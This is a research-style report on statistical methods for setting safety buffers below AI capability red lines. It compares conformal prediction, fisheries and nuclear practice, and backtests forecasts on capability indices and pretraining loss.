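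### Using a record of real forecasts

The regression measures how far the scores of past models fall from a line fitted to those same scores. Forecasts made in advance usually have larger errors. If the developer has kept such forecasts, it can skip the regression and calculate the buffer from their errors, ideally using only forecasts made about as far ahead as the one it now needs.

*Prediction Limits*, from the US measurement standards agency NIST, gives the standard formula for this case. For a single new model, the one-sided buffer is the average past error plus t × s × √(1 + 1/n), where s is the standard deviation of the n past errors and t has n − 1 degrees of freedom. With eight errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 5% buffer is 4.0 points and the 1% buffer is 6.4. These are smaller than the regression's buffers only because the example keeps s at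 2. Errors from real six-month forecasts would normally have a larger standard deviation because they would include mistakes about the slope.

With only three past errors and the same s, the 5% buffer is 6.7 points and the 1% buffer is 16.1. A buffer that wide would trigger a warning for almost any model worth training. EPA requires at least eight measurements for this reason, although the formula can be computed with three.

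EPA also recommends screening the data for outliers but discourages deleting them automatically. In groundwater monitoring, keeping an extreme value raises the limit and can hide real contamination. For an AI developer, the danger is in deleting one, because the buffer exists to cover events such as a model beating its forecast by 10 points. Deleting that result as a fluke would narrow the buffer and cause misses.

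### Ranking past errors

The methods above all assume that forecast errors follow a bell curve, and eight errors are far too few to test that assumption. The 1% buffer of 8.5 points is especially doubtful. Eight models provide almost no information about an event that happens once in a hundred, so the figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

Conformal prediction avoids the assumption by ranking past errors instead of fitting a curve to them. Suppose again that a developer has eight past errors and is about to observe a ninth. If nothing sets the ninth apart from the others, each of the nine is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the new error exceeds all the old ones is one in nine, or 11%. If the largest past error was +3.0 points, a buffer of 3.0 points has at most an 11% chance of being too small, whatever the shape of the distribution.

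The general procedure is in Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The developer sorts its n past errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position k:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − alpha), rounded up

With 19 errors and an alpha of 5%, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the buffer is the largest error. With 39 errors, k is 38, and the developer can use the second largest. With 18 errors, 19 × 0.95 is 18.05, so k rounds up to 19, but there is no nineteenth error. Angelopoulos and Bates then set the bound to infinity, which means a warning before every model, however low its forecast.

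A finite bound therefore requires alpha to be at least 1/(n + 1). A 95% one-sided bound requires at least 19 past errors, and a 99% bound requires 99. Eight errors support a confidence level of at most 8/9, or about 89%. A developer that makes one forecast a quarter would take almost five years to collect 19 errors and about 25 years to collect 99.

A buffer should use signed errors. Most introductions to the method rank absolute errors, which ignore direction and give a symmetric interval, so a model that fell 10 points short of its forecast would widen the buffer as much as one that beat it by 10. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that the guarantee holds for any way of scoring errors, including signed errors, and for any sample size.

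However, this guarantee holds only on average across all the records a developer might have had. A particular developer has one record, which may happen to contain only mild surprises. With 19 errors and a 5% target, there is about a 38% chance that the true miss probability is above 5%, and about a 14% chance that it is above 10%. EPA gives the equivalent figure for eight measurements, a confidence of only 34% that the largest covers 95% of future values.

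A developer who wants to be 95% confident in its own buffer needs about three times as many errors:

| Tolerated miss probability | Errors needed for any finite buffer | Errors needed for 95% confidence in that buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

The last column follows from EPA's formula for the case where the largest past error sets the limit. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 observations for most purposes, which is easy to collect in image recognition but infeasible for frontier models.

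A model's forecast errors on different benchmarks are not independent, because an unexpectedly strong model will tend to beat its forecasts on many benchmarks at once. Testing eight models on ten benchmarks therefore gives fewer than eighty independent errors. EPA similarly warns that repeated laboratory tests of one water sample do not count as independent samples. Pooling forecasts from several developers is a more promising way to enlarge the record, provided that the developers forecast in similar ways and their models do not all improve for the same reason at the same time.

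The ranking argument also requires that the trend was not fitted to any of the models whose errors are ranked. The simplest way to ensure this is to fit the trend on half of the models and measure errors on the other half. A developer with eight models would then have four errors and could support a bound of 80% at best. Forecasters in practice use their data more efficiently by forecasting each model's score, recording the error, and then refitting the trend with the new score included.

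Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, analyse a procedure of this kind. It compares the new observation with each earlier one, using the forecaster as it stood when that earlier one arrived. They prove that the chance of a miss is at most 2 × alpha, however the forecaster changes along the way, and that it moves closer to alpha if the forecaster is stable. To guarantee at most a 5% chance of a miss, a developer would have to set alpha to 2.5%, which requires 39 past errors instead of 19. The proof assumes that the observations were equally likely to arrive in any order, which is not true of scores that rise over time. The factor of two is therefore best read as an indication of how much refitting can raise the chance of a miss when that assumption holds.

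### When the pace of progress changes

Forecast errors are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, which means nothing sets the next error apart from the earlier ones. The errors don't have to be normally distributed or even independent, but an error's date must carry no information about its size.

A change in the pace of progress breaks this condition. In the worked example, capability rises by 3 points a quarter. If the pace doubles just after the eighth model, a forecast from the old line is 6 points too low after six months, even before ordinary forecast error is added. The 5% buffer was 5.3 points, so a model with a forecast just below the threshold would now be more likely than not to cross R. Ranking also fails, because the largest of eight errors from the slow period is a poor guide to errors in the fast one. The regression formula has the same problem because it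 assumes past and future errors come from one distribution around one line.

A slowdown also breaks exchangeability, but it makes forecasts too high and produces false alarms. An acceleration is the dangerous case for a designer worried about misses. Several companies' red lines for automated AI research describe such an acceleration, so the buffer calculation is least reliable near the lines where a company most needs it.

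*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial remedy by generalizing the method so that recent errors can count for more than old ones. The guarantee then weakens as conditions drift. In the form that Angelopoulos and Bates present, the loss is at most twice the weighted average drift, where drift is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If 19 equally weighted errors each come from conditions that differ from today's by 10 percentage points in this sense, a 95% guarantee drops to 76%. True coverage may be much better than this worst case, but nobody can know the drift in advance.

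Giving less weight to old errors also effectively shortens a record that is already short. For a finite 5% buffer, the weights must add up to at least 19, where an error at full weight counts as one. Suppose the newest error has a weight of 0.9 and each earlier error has 10% less weight than the one after it. However long the record grows, the weights never add up to more than 9, so the developer can never support a finite bound with more than 90% coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates show the approach working well on weather data, where a version that used only recent errors recovered quickly after an abrupt change, but that dataset had thousands of observations.

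Other methods widen the interval after each miss and narrow it after each success. They can handle almost any kind of change, but Cheng and colleagues point out that they typically guarantee only that the long-run share of misses will approach alpha. They are a poor fit for choosing a buffer for a catastrophic capability, because a developer makes only a few such decisions and these methods widen the buffer only after a miss.

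A simpler safeguard is to look at past errors in the order they occurred. If forecasts are unbiased and the pace is steady, positive and negative errors should be about equally common, and five positive errors in a row would have only a 1 in 32 chance. A developer who sees such a run should refit the trend to recent models and widen the buffer. With quarterly models, though, the run takes more than a year to appear, and the next model may already have crossed R by then.

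## How do other fields set the gap between a warning level and a limit?

Fisheries managers, nuclear engineers and measurement laboratories use versions of the z × sigma rule to set buffers from estimates of error. They have much more data than AI developers do. Even so, fisheries scientists and nuclear regulators later found that some of their buffers had been too small.

### Fish stocks

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on fishing in the northeast Atlantic. For a well-studied stock, its scientists estimate a limit, which is the weight of breeding fish below which the stock may struggle to replenish itself. The danger lies below this limit, so the warning level has to be above it. Magnusson, in *Bpa*, the manual page for a program that calculates the warning level, takes the formula from the technical guidelines of ICES (2017):

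warning level = limit × exp(1.645 × sigma)

Sigma is the standard error of the logarithm of the stock's estimated size, so a sigma of 0.2 means a typical error of about 20%. The multiplier of 1.645 corresponds to a tolerated miss probability of 5%. With a sigma of 0.2, the warning level is 1.39 times the limit, so if the limit is 100,000 tonnes, scientists need an estimate of 139,000 tonnes to be 95% sure that the stock is above it. With a sigma of 0.4, they would need 193,000 tonnes.

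Multiplying suits any quantity whose errors are proportional to its size, such as effective compute. A developer could use the same formula to set a buffer as a ratio, but would divide the red line by the exponential instead of multiplying, because the danger lies above the red line.

On the west coast of the United States, the Pacific Fishery Management Council starts from an overfishing limit, the largest catch that scientists think a stock can sustain, and cuts it to allow for scientific error. The managers choose P-star, the tolerated probability that the allowed catch is above the true limit. P-star does the job of alpha, and z is the matching multiplier:

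allowed catch = overfishing limit × exp(−z × sigma)

The council caps P-star at 45%, for which z is only 0.126. A P-star of 50% would mean no buffer. The council's original sigma for well-studied stocks was 0.36. *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments* (2019) gives the resulting multiplier as 0.956, a cut of about 4%.

The sigma of 0.36 came from *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011), which compared repeated assessments of the same stock because nobody can count the fish to check them. For example, if scientists estimated a stock's 1995 size in 2001, 2005 and 2009, the spread of the three estimates indicates how wrong any one of them may be. The data covered 81 assessments of 17 species. For stocks with less data, the council's scientific committee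 assumed that sigma was two or four times as large.

A tolerated probability of 45% is very lax compared with the previous calculations. If forecasts of AI capability had a sigma of 4 points, a 45% tolerance would put the warning threshold half a point below the red line, whereas the 5% that ICES uses would put it 6.6 points below. The higher tolerance is probably reasonable for fish, because a year of slight overfishing does limited harm and managers can reduce the catch later. Regulators are more cautious with marine mammals. Ralston and colleagues describe a rule that starts from the 20th percentile of the latest population estimate.

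### Why the groundfish sigma was too small

In 2019 the council's scientists raised the baseline sigma from 0.36 to 0.50. The old figure measured disagreement about how many fish there had been. But the buffer applies to a future year's catch limit, which also depends on how fast people can safely harvest the stock and how many young fish survive.

*Estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing limits* (Privitera-Johnson and Punt, 2019) measured how much each of these differences mattered. Repeating the original method with newer assessments gave a sigma of 0.389, so more data barely changed the result. Projecting the stock forward raised it to 0.422, and comparing projected catch limits instead of projected stock sizes raised it to 0.533. The committee started with the 0.439 from one-year projections and scaled it up to get its final figure, because the species with usable data had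 shown less disagreement than the full set.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by measuring its errors in forecasting a benchmark score when the red line is a dangerous ability that the score only partly tracks. More benchmark forecasts would not fix this.

The committee also made sigma grow as an assessment ages, by 7.5% of the baseline each year. Scientists found this rate by projecting each stock from their best estimate and from a more pessimistic one, with the same catches, and measuring how quickly the projections diverged. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019), the cut for a well-studied stock at a P-star of 45% had been a constant 4.4%. With the change, it became 6.1% in the first year and 10.0% in the tenth. Only a full assessment or a proper update restarts the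 count of years, so entering the latest catches into an old model is not enough.

At a P-star of 45%, the error in sigma had little effect on the actual risk, but it would have mattered much more under a strict target. The table shows how a buffer calculated with a sigma of 0.36 performs when the true value is higher.

| Intended chance of exceeding the limit | Actual chance if sigma is 0.50 | Actual chance if sigma is 0.84 (ten-year-old assessment) |
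|---|---|---|
| 45% | 46% | 48% |
| 5% | 12% | 24% |
| 1% | 5% | 16% |

So a developer that wants a 1% chance of a miss needs a much better estimate of sigma than the fishery managers did, but will have far fewer observations to base it on.

Sigma also depends on whether a stock's size is measured in absolute or relative terms. Punt, Day and colleagues applied the method of Ralston and colleagues to Australian stocks in *Retrospective investigation of assessment uncertainty for fish stocks off southeast Australia* (2017). Sigma was 0.37 for a stock's absolute size, almost the same as in the United States, but only 0.18 for its size relative to its average in 1986–1992. Under the ICES formula, the warning level would be 1.84 times the limit for absolute size and 1.34 times the limit for relative size.

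Both figures are based on the assumption that the average of all the assessments is correct. If the latest assessment is correct instead, they rise to 0.60 and 0.31. It is hard to say which assumption is right, since the latest assessment has the most data but may also contain a new mistake.

Variation between assessments captures more kinds of error than any single model's reported margin, because different teams choose different assumptions, software and data. It still misses any error that all the teams share, so the Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments* describes this variation as a basis for a minimum buffer.

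### The groundfish record

Catches exceeded an annual limit only six times between 2011 and 2024, out of about 570 combinations of stock and year, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Flexibilities and Adaptive Management in the Groundfish Fishery* (2025). Two of the six involved shortbelly rockfish, for which managers had set the limit artificially low.

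This is weaker evidence for the buffer than it looks. In each of those years, boats caught less than half of the permitted amount for more than 60% of stocks, so most of the limits were hardly tested. A catch below the permitted amount may also have been above the true overfishing limit, which nobody observes. We therefore can't confirm that the permitted amounts were right from the fact that boats mostly stayed within them. Similarly, a developer that never trains a model past its own warning threshold can't confirm from that record that the threshold was set correctly.

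The larger sigma was unpopular. Between 2020 and 2025, catch limits fell by 58% for canary rockfish and 68% for shortspine thornyhead, because of both new assessments and the wider buffer. Staff analysed a proposal to raise the cap on P-star from 45% to 49.9%, which would reduce the cut for a new assessment from 6.1% to about 0.1%. The cap was still 45% in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026).

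The Pacific Fishery Management Council left almost no buffer for widow rockfish in 2027, despite the default rule. That rule would have set an overfishing limit of 4,916 tonnes and an allowed catch of 4,596 tonnes, 59% below the 2025 catch limit, according to the council's decision summary for *April 8-12, 2026* (2026). In June the council instead adopted a limit of 6,239 tonnes and an allowed catch of 6,238 tonnes, according to its summary for *June 12-15, 2026* (2026). The council's scientists had recommended the higher limit, using a different stand-in for the largest sustainable catch, and called the approach justifiable but limited to this case.

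They may well be right about widow rockfish. But the buffer shrank from 320 tonnes to 1 tonne, and the limit itself rose by 1,323 tonnes, about four times the original buffer. A formula for the buffer does not help much if pressure can raise the limit that far.

### Nuclear trip setpoints

In a nuclear plant, the safety analysis assumes that automatic protection will begin before a quantity such as pressure passes a certain value, called the analytical limit. The instruments that measure the pressure have errors, so engineers set the trip setpoint, the reading at which protection actually starts, on the safe side of that limit. When the danger comes from a rising value:

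trip setpoint = analytical limit − total instrument uncertainty

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) accepts the method in the International Society of Automation's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), a standard that the society reaffirmed in 2025. Engineers add known biases directly, because a sensor that always reads 1 unit too low will do so every time. They combine independent random errors by squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root:

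total uncertainty = √(e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …) + biases

In an invented example, the analytical limit is 100 units, and a channel has random errors of up to 1.2 units from its sensor, 0.9 from its electronics and 2.0 from drift between calibrations. The combined random error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 2.5 units. A bias of 1 unit brings the total to 3.5, so the setpoint is 96.5. Adding all the errors directly would give 5.1 units and a setpoint of 94.9. The lower setpoint would shut the plant down more often for no good reason, since independent errors rarely all reach their worst values in the same direction at once.

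The largest error dominates this sum. Removing the electronics error would reduce the combined figure only from 2.5 to 2.3, while halving the drift would reduce it to 1.8. Engineers can therefore use the calculation to find the error most worth reducing. It is valid only if every term covers the same number of standard deviations and the errors are independent. If heat in a room disturbs both the sensor and the electronics, engineers have to add those two errors directly or account for the connection in another way.

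The allowance for instrument drift depends on whether the drift in one period is independent of the drift in the last. Suppose a manufacturer states that an instrument drifts by up to 0.25% of its range every six months, and the plant calibrates it every 24 months. If the six-month drifts are independent, the root-sum-of-squares rule gives a total of 0.5%. If the instrument keeps drifting in the same direction, the total is 1.0%. The commission's staff and outside parties have argued over which calculation to use.

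When a developer forecasts several quarters ahead, random surprises partly cancel, so their total error grows with the square root of time. But a lasting change in the pace of progress pushes every quarter's error in the same direction, so those errors have to be added.

Since 2018 the standard has required a 95/95 estimate for each random error, meaning that engineers must be 95% confident that their bound covers at least 95% of cases. This is stricter than an ordinary 5% buffer. For the earlier record of eight forecast errors, assuming the errors follow a bell curve, a one-sided 95/95 bound would widen the buffer from 4.0 to 6.4 points.

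If an engineer has too little data for a 95/95 estimate, the standard calls for a bounding value with a documented basis. The engineer then uses that value in the calculation as if it were a 95/95 term.

A large error estimate is conservative when engineers set the buffer, but not when they check whether an instrument still works, because a wide tolerance can let a faulty instrument pass. The standard therefore favours larger estimates for setting the buffer and smaller ones for checking instruments.

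Engineers at many older nuclear plants set the permitted values without a consistent, formal analysis of instrument error. The commission reports that inadequate allowances for drift and changing conditions led to operating problems and may have caused some plants to run outside their permitted values. Once plants started formal programs, they found that the setpoints in their calibration procedures conflicted with their own engineering calculations. Before 2018, the standard explained how to combine errors but did not specify how cautious each estimate should be. Google's first policy similarly left "confident" undefined.

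### Guard bands

A factory that tests its products has the same difficulty near the edge of a specification. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which writes international guidance on measurement, calls the buffer a guard band. In its guide to deciding whether an item meets a specification, JCGM (2012) defines the band's width, w, as the distance between the specified limit and the stricter limit that the factory uses for acceptance. A common choice is:

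w = 2u

Here u is the measurement's standard uncertainty (its sigma). If errors follow a bell curve, the probability that an accepted item is outside the specification is at most 2.3% with this guard band. Like alpha, the 2.3% applies to an item exactly at the acceptance limit. With no guard band, the probability can be as high as 50%.

The number of good items the factory rejects depends on both what it makes and how well it measures. JCGM gives the example of a machine that makes resistors, 10% of which are out of specification. With a narrow guard band of half of u, the factory accepts 84 of every 100 resistors, one of which is bad. It rejects the other 16, seven of which (44%) are good.

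The factory can calculate this only because it has measured a large sample of its output and knows how often resistors fall near the limit. An AI developer does not know how often models in general come close to a red line, so it cannot calculate in the same way what share of its warnings will be false alarms. It can still use the 2.3% figure, which applies to one item with one measured value and requires only the measurement's uncertainty and little prior information about the item.

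JCGM also describes guard bands beyond the limit, for when someone wants clear proof before acting. Police who use a radar with 2% uncertainty and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit should write a ticket only at 107 km/h or above. A developer that stops only when it has strong evidence that a model has crossed a red line has likewise placed its effective threshold above the line, even if its policy describes a buffer below it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy instead put the burden of proof on showing that a model had not crossed the line.

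### What AI developers can borrow

A developer can repeat a test on one model as often as it likes, so it can use guard bands almost unchanged to account for random variation in test scores. In one of JCGM's examples, a laboratory needs only ten samples to set its guard band for a banned steroid. But testing one model ten times doesn't show how far off the forecast for the next model will be.

Fisheries managers deal with poor data by multiplying sigma, and a developer with a short record could likewise start from an industry-wide figure and double it. But a large sigma requires a very large buffer when the tolerated chance of error is low. For its least-studied stocks, the groundfish council uses a sigma of 2.0, which reduces the catch by 22% at a P-star of 45% but would reduce it by 96% at 5%. The council can use such a large sigma because it tolerates a high chance of being wrong. A developer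 that uses the same sigma but accepts only a 1% chance of a miss would get a warning before almost every model.

The bounding estimate from the nuclear standard is more useful here. A developer could ask experts for the largest forecast error they consider plausible, publish the reasoning and use that figure until it has enough data. The figure would still be a judgement without the statistical support of a 95/95 term, and the experts and the forecast may both underestimate the pace of progress for the same reasons. But outsiders would have a specific figure to dispute.

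Fish stocks are measured in a fixed unit, the tonne, but scores on a capability index can shift when its makers add new benchmarks. The Australian results suggest measuring a model's distance from a reference model that takes the same tests, instead of relying on an absolute score. This would help most when a revision moves all the scores together. Punt and colleagues found the largest gain for stocks whose successive assessments agreed on the trend but disagreed on the absolute size. A relative scale helps much less if a revision changes the trend.

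Red lines for AI resemble fishing limits more than nuclear ones, because people have to infer AI red lines and may disagree about the method. An ICES workshop (2022) considered simpler rules for defining its stock limits. Under these rules, about two thirds of the well-studied stocks would have had a limit set as a fraction of the stock's unfished size. Participants objected that populations may be more vulnerable at low numbers than scientists had thought.

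If experts can place a red line on the capability scale, the spread of their answers gives a sigma for the red line. With a sigma of 4 points for the forecast and 3 for the red line, the combined sigma is 5 points if the errors are independent, and the 5% buffer widens from 6.6 points to 8.2. If the errors share a cause and push in the same direction, the combined sigma is 7 points and the buffer is 11.5. Neither calculation covers a mistake that all the experts make.

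A developer could copy the division of labour in the US groundfish system without any data. Scientists there set sigma, and managers choose how much risk to accept. By law, the managers cannot use their tolerance for risk to raise the catch above what the scientists recommend. Anthropic's version 2.2 left both judgements to the same two people. A developer could instead have a separate team estimate the forecast error, let its executives choose alpha, and publish both numbers. The widow rockfish decision suggests that it should also fix in advance who may move the red line and on what evidence, because once a formula sets the buffer, people who want to continue can press to move the line instead.

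## How large are the errors in AI capability forecasts, and on what scale?

Some forecasts of AI capability have missed by less than a month of progress and others by more than two years. The same model can be a large surprise on one scale and no surprise on another, so a developer has to choose a scale before calculating a buffer.

### Compute, time and test scores

Effective compute, the unit of the early sixfold buffers, is convenient because a developer decides in advance how much computation to spend on a training run. But the raw amount is a poor guide to capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and outsiders had tended to assume much larger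 training runs. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from adjusting for better methods, which a developer has to estimate.

Forecast errors measured in months are easy to compare with the time it takes to build safeguards, but a three-month buffer has to cover more new capability when progress is fast. Forecasters also tend to date models by their release, although companies have them earlier. Anthropic's charts in December 2026 included models from August, September and November that it had not released, and the November model scored well above its best public model. Plotting only the public models would have placed the frontier too low.

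A score on a single benchmark is easy to understand, but it cannot pass 100%, and it may stay near zero until models are quite capable. A capability index covers a longer range by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes an index on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Anthropic uses its own version, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The notes page *Epoch AI* warns against comparing the two directly, because little data links the internal tests to the public ones.

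### Common limits based on loss

Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing them well. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same quantity in another form.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss as a shared scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training good predictors, so progress in prediction is what to track. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone.

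The "common limits" OpenAI proposes for training are red lines, and they would need a buffer like any other. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

Loss is useful as a warning signal because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, but it is harder to use as a common scale. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for. In the comments, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that a company could deliberately worsen its loss with almost no harm to the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that this was possible, but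 thought most other measures would be easier to game.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the proposal and calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as listed in the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), beside Epoch AI's scores.

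| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch's scores agree closely with Anthropic's, but they are not an independent check because Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and used much of its data.

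GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart at almost the same loss. A developer that measured its buffer in loss would have to allow for that whole gap, which is about 19 months of progress at the 13.6 points a year that Anthropic's models were gaining up to early 2026. Effective compute has the same weakness if a developer estimates it from loss, as Anthropic planned to in 2023. By that measure, o1 was no advance on GPT-4o, so a rule requiring a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute would not have applied, and only the rule requiring a test every three months would have led to a test of o1.

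Kaplan also objects that a company could make the loss look worse by changing how it trains a model or formats the test, and that a limit on loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

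The figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 are a strong argument against using loss alone to decide where a red line is, but a weaker one against using it as an early warning. An unexpectedly low loss is still a good reason to test a model before reinforcement learning makes it more capable, as long as nobody treats an ordinary loss as evidence of safety.

### Does a point always mean the same thing?

To calculate a buffer in points, a developer subtracts one score from another. This makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, just as a degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming at any temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has this property. A higher score usually indicates a better model, but not how much better it is.

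AI progress looks very different on two popular scales. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Lewis notes that if capability rises in proportion to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all the progress before it. Progress looks much steadier on Epoch's index.

The distances on Epoch's index depend on an assumption about how capability turns into test scores:

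score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. If α is 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other S-shaped curves fit the data about as well and would give different distances.

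Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem. A larger one is that people keep designing new benchmarks to separate the latest models. If progress slowed but the new benchmarks separated models more and more finely, the index could still rise steadily. Epoch's method can distinguish this from steady progress only by assuming that the same curve, shifted or stretched, fits every benchmark.

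Lewis is probably right that no scale has equal intervals, but some rules for setting a buffer are less affected by this than others. In an invented example, a forecaster expects the next model to have a time horizon of about 16 hours. Measured in doublings, the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. The red line is at 60 hours and the tolerated miss probability is 1%. The model has a 2.8% chance of crossing the line, so the developer should get a warning.

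If the forecaster works in doublings and adds 2.326 standard deviations to the mean, the result is 80 hours and the developer gets the warning. In hours, the same forecast has a mean of 20.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, so the same formula gives 57.5 hours and no warning. The results differ because the formula only works for bell curves, and this forecast is a bell curve in doublings but lopsided in hours.

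A quantile rule avoids this problem. The forecaster finds the level that the model has only a 1% chance of exceeding and gives a warning if that level is above the red line. The answer is 80 hours on either scale. For any change of scale, f, that keeps models in the same order:

P(C > R) = P(f(C) > f(R))

The chance of crossing the line stays the same, and so does the decision.

However, the forecaster still has to estimate the quantile, and doing so by ranking past errors, as in conformal prediction, doesn't fully avoid Lewis's objection. If a model beat its forecast of 130 by 5 points, using that error for a model with a forecast of 160 assumes that 5 points mean the same at both levels. It helps to choose a scale on which past errors were about equally large at low and high scores. For time horizons, this probably means measuring errors in doublings.

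A forecaster can check its record without the assumption by publishing an upper bound for each model in advance and counting how many models exceed their bounds. If each bound has a 5% chance of being exceeded, this should happen for about one model in twenty. Changing the scale doesn't affect the count. However, the count doesn't show how much wider the bounds should have been, and a developer with few models learns little from it.

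### Test noise

Test scores are uncertain even for models that already exist. On Epoch's index, the upper end of the published interval was 2.1 points above the score for o3, 4.4 points above for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.9 points above for GPT-5.2. If about 5% of the probability is above each interval, the buffer needs to be roughly 2 to 5 points to cover test noise alone.

Measurements become noisier when a model's abilities exceed what its tests were built to measure. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This test could not have shown whether the model had crossed a red line set at 40 hours. METR described the model as "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks, as quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

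The top of that interval is 3.4 times the estimate. If it is a 95% interval, a buffer with a one-sided 5% error rate would be a factor of about 2.8. Time horizons had recently been doubling about every three and a half months, so the buffer for test noise alone would equal about five months of progress.

A developer can reduce this error by paying for more and harder tasks, but it has to keep doing so as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

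### Trend error

A forecast that extends the trend from past models also fails if progress departs from that trend. Epoch found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The table below uses Epoch's scores to estimate how far off a simple forecast would have been. It starts with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and includes only models that set a new record on the index. Each row fits a straight line to some of these models and extends it to predict the score of a record-setting model five to seven months later. The last column gives the 5% buffer, calculated with the prediction formula for a regression.

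| Models used for the trend | Model forecast | Forecast | Actual score | Error | 5% buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, to May 2024 | o1 (December 2024) | 131.9 | 142.3 | +10.4 | 5.8 |
| Eight, to December 2024 | o3-pro (June 2025) | 139.4 | 148.8 | +9.3 | 9.4 |
| Eleven, to June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 148.2 | 154.0 | +5.8 | 9.5 |
| Five, September 2024 to June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 155.2 | 154.0 | −1.2 | 5.3 |

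The error for o1 was 10.4 points, nearly twice the 5% buffer and slightly more than the 1% buffer of 10.1 points. At the old pace of about 4.5 points a year, that was more than two years of progress. The formula's later buffers were wide enough, but only because o1's distance from the line had increased the measured scatter.

The last row shows the benefit of dropping old data. A line through the five most recent record-setting models came within about a point of Gemini 3 Pro's score, with a much narrower buffer. But a forecaster could drop the old data only after deciding that a new trend had begun, and in December 2024 that would have meant relying on data from two models.

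This backtest is rough because Epoch calculated these scores later, partly from newer benchmarks, so no forecaster had them in 2024. Three of the four rows also use one straight line for a period when progress sped up, which makes positive errors almost certain. Still, a straight line was an ordinary choice in mid-2024, and there was no reason to reject it based on six models.

The size of the error also depends on whose models are in the trend. nostalgebraist (2024) observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. If that is right, a forecaster who followed only Anthropic's models would have done well in 2024 and been surprised more than a year later. OpenAI's acceleration could have served as a warning, so developers have good reason to look at each other's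 forecast errors as well as their own.

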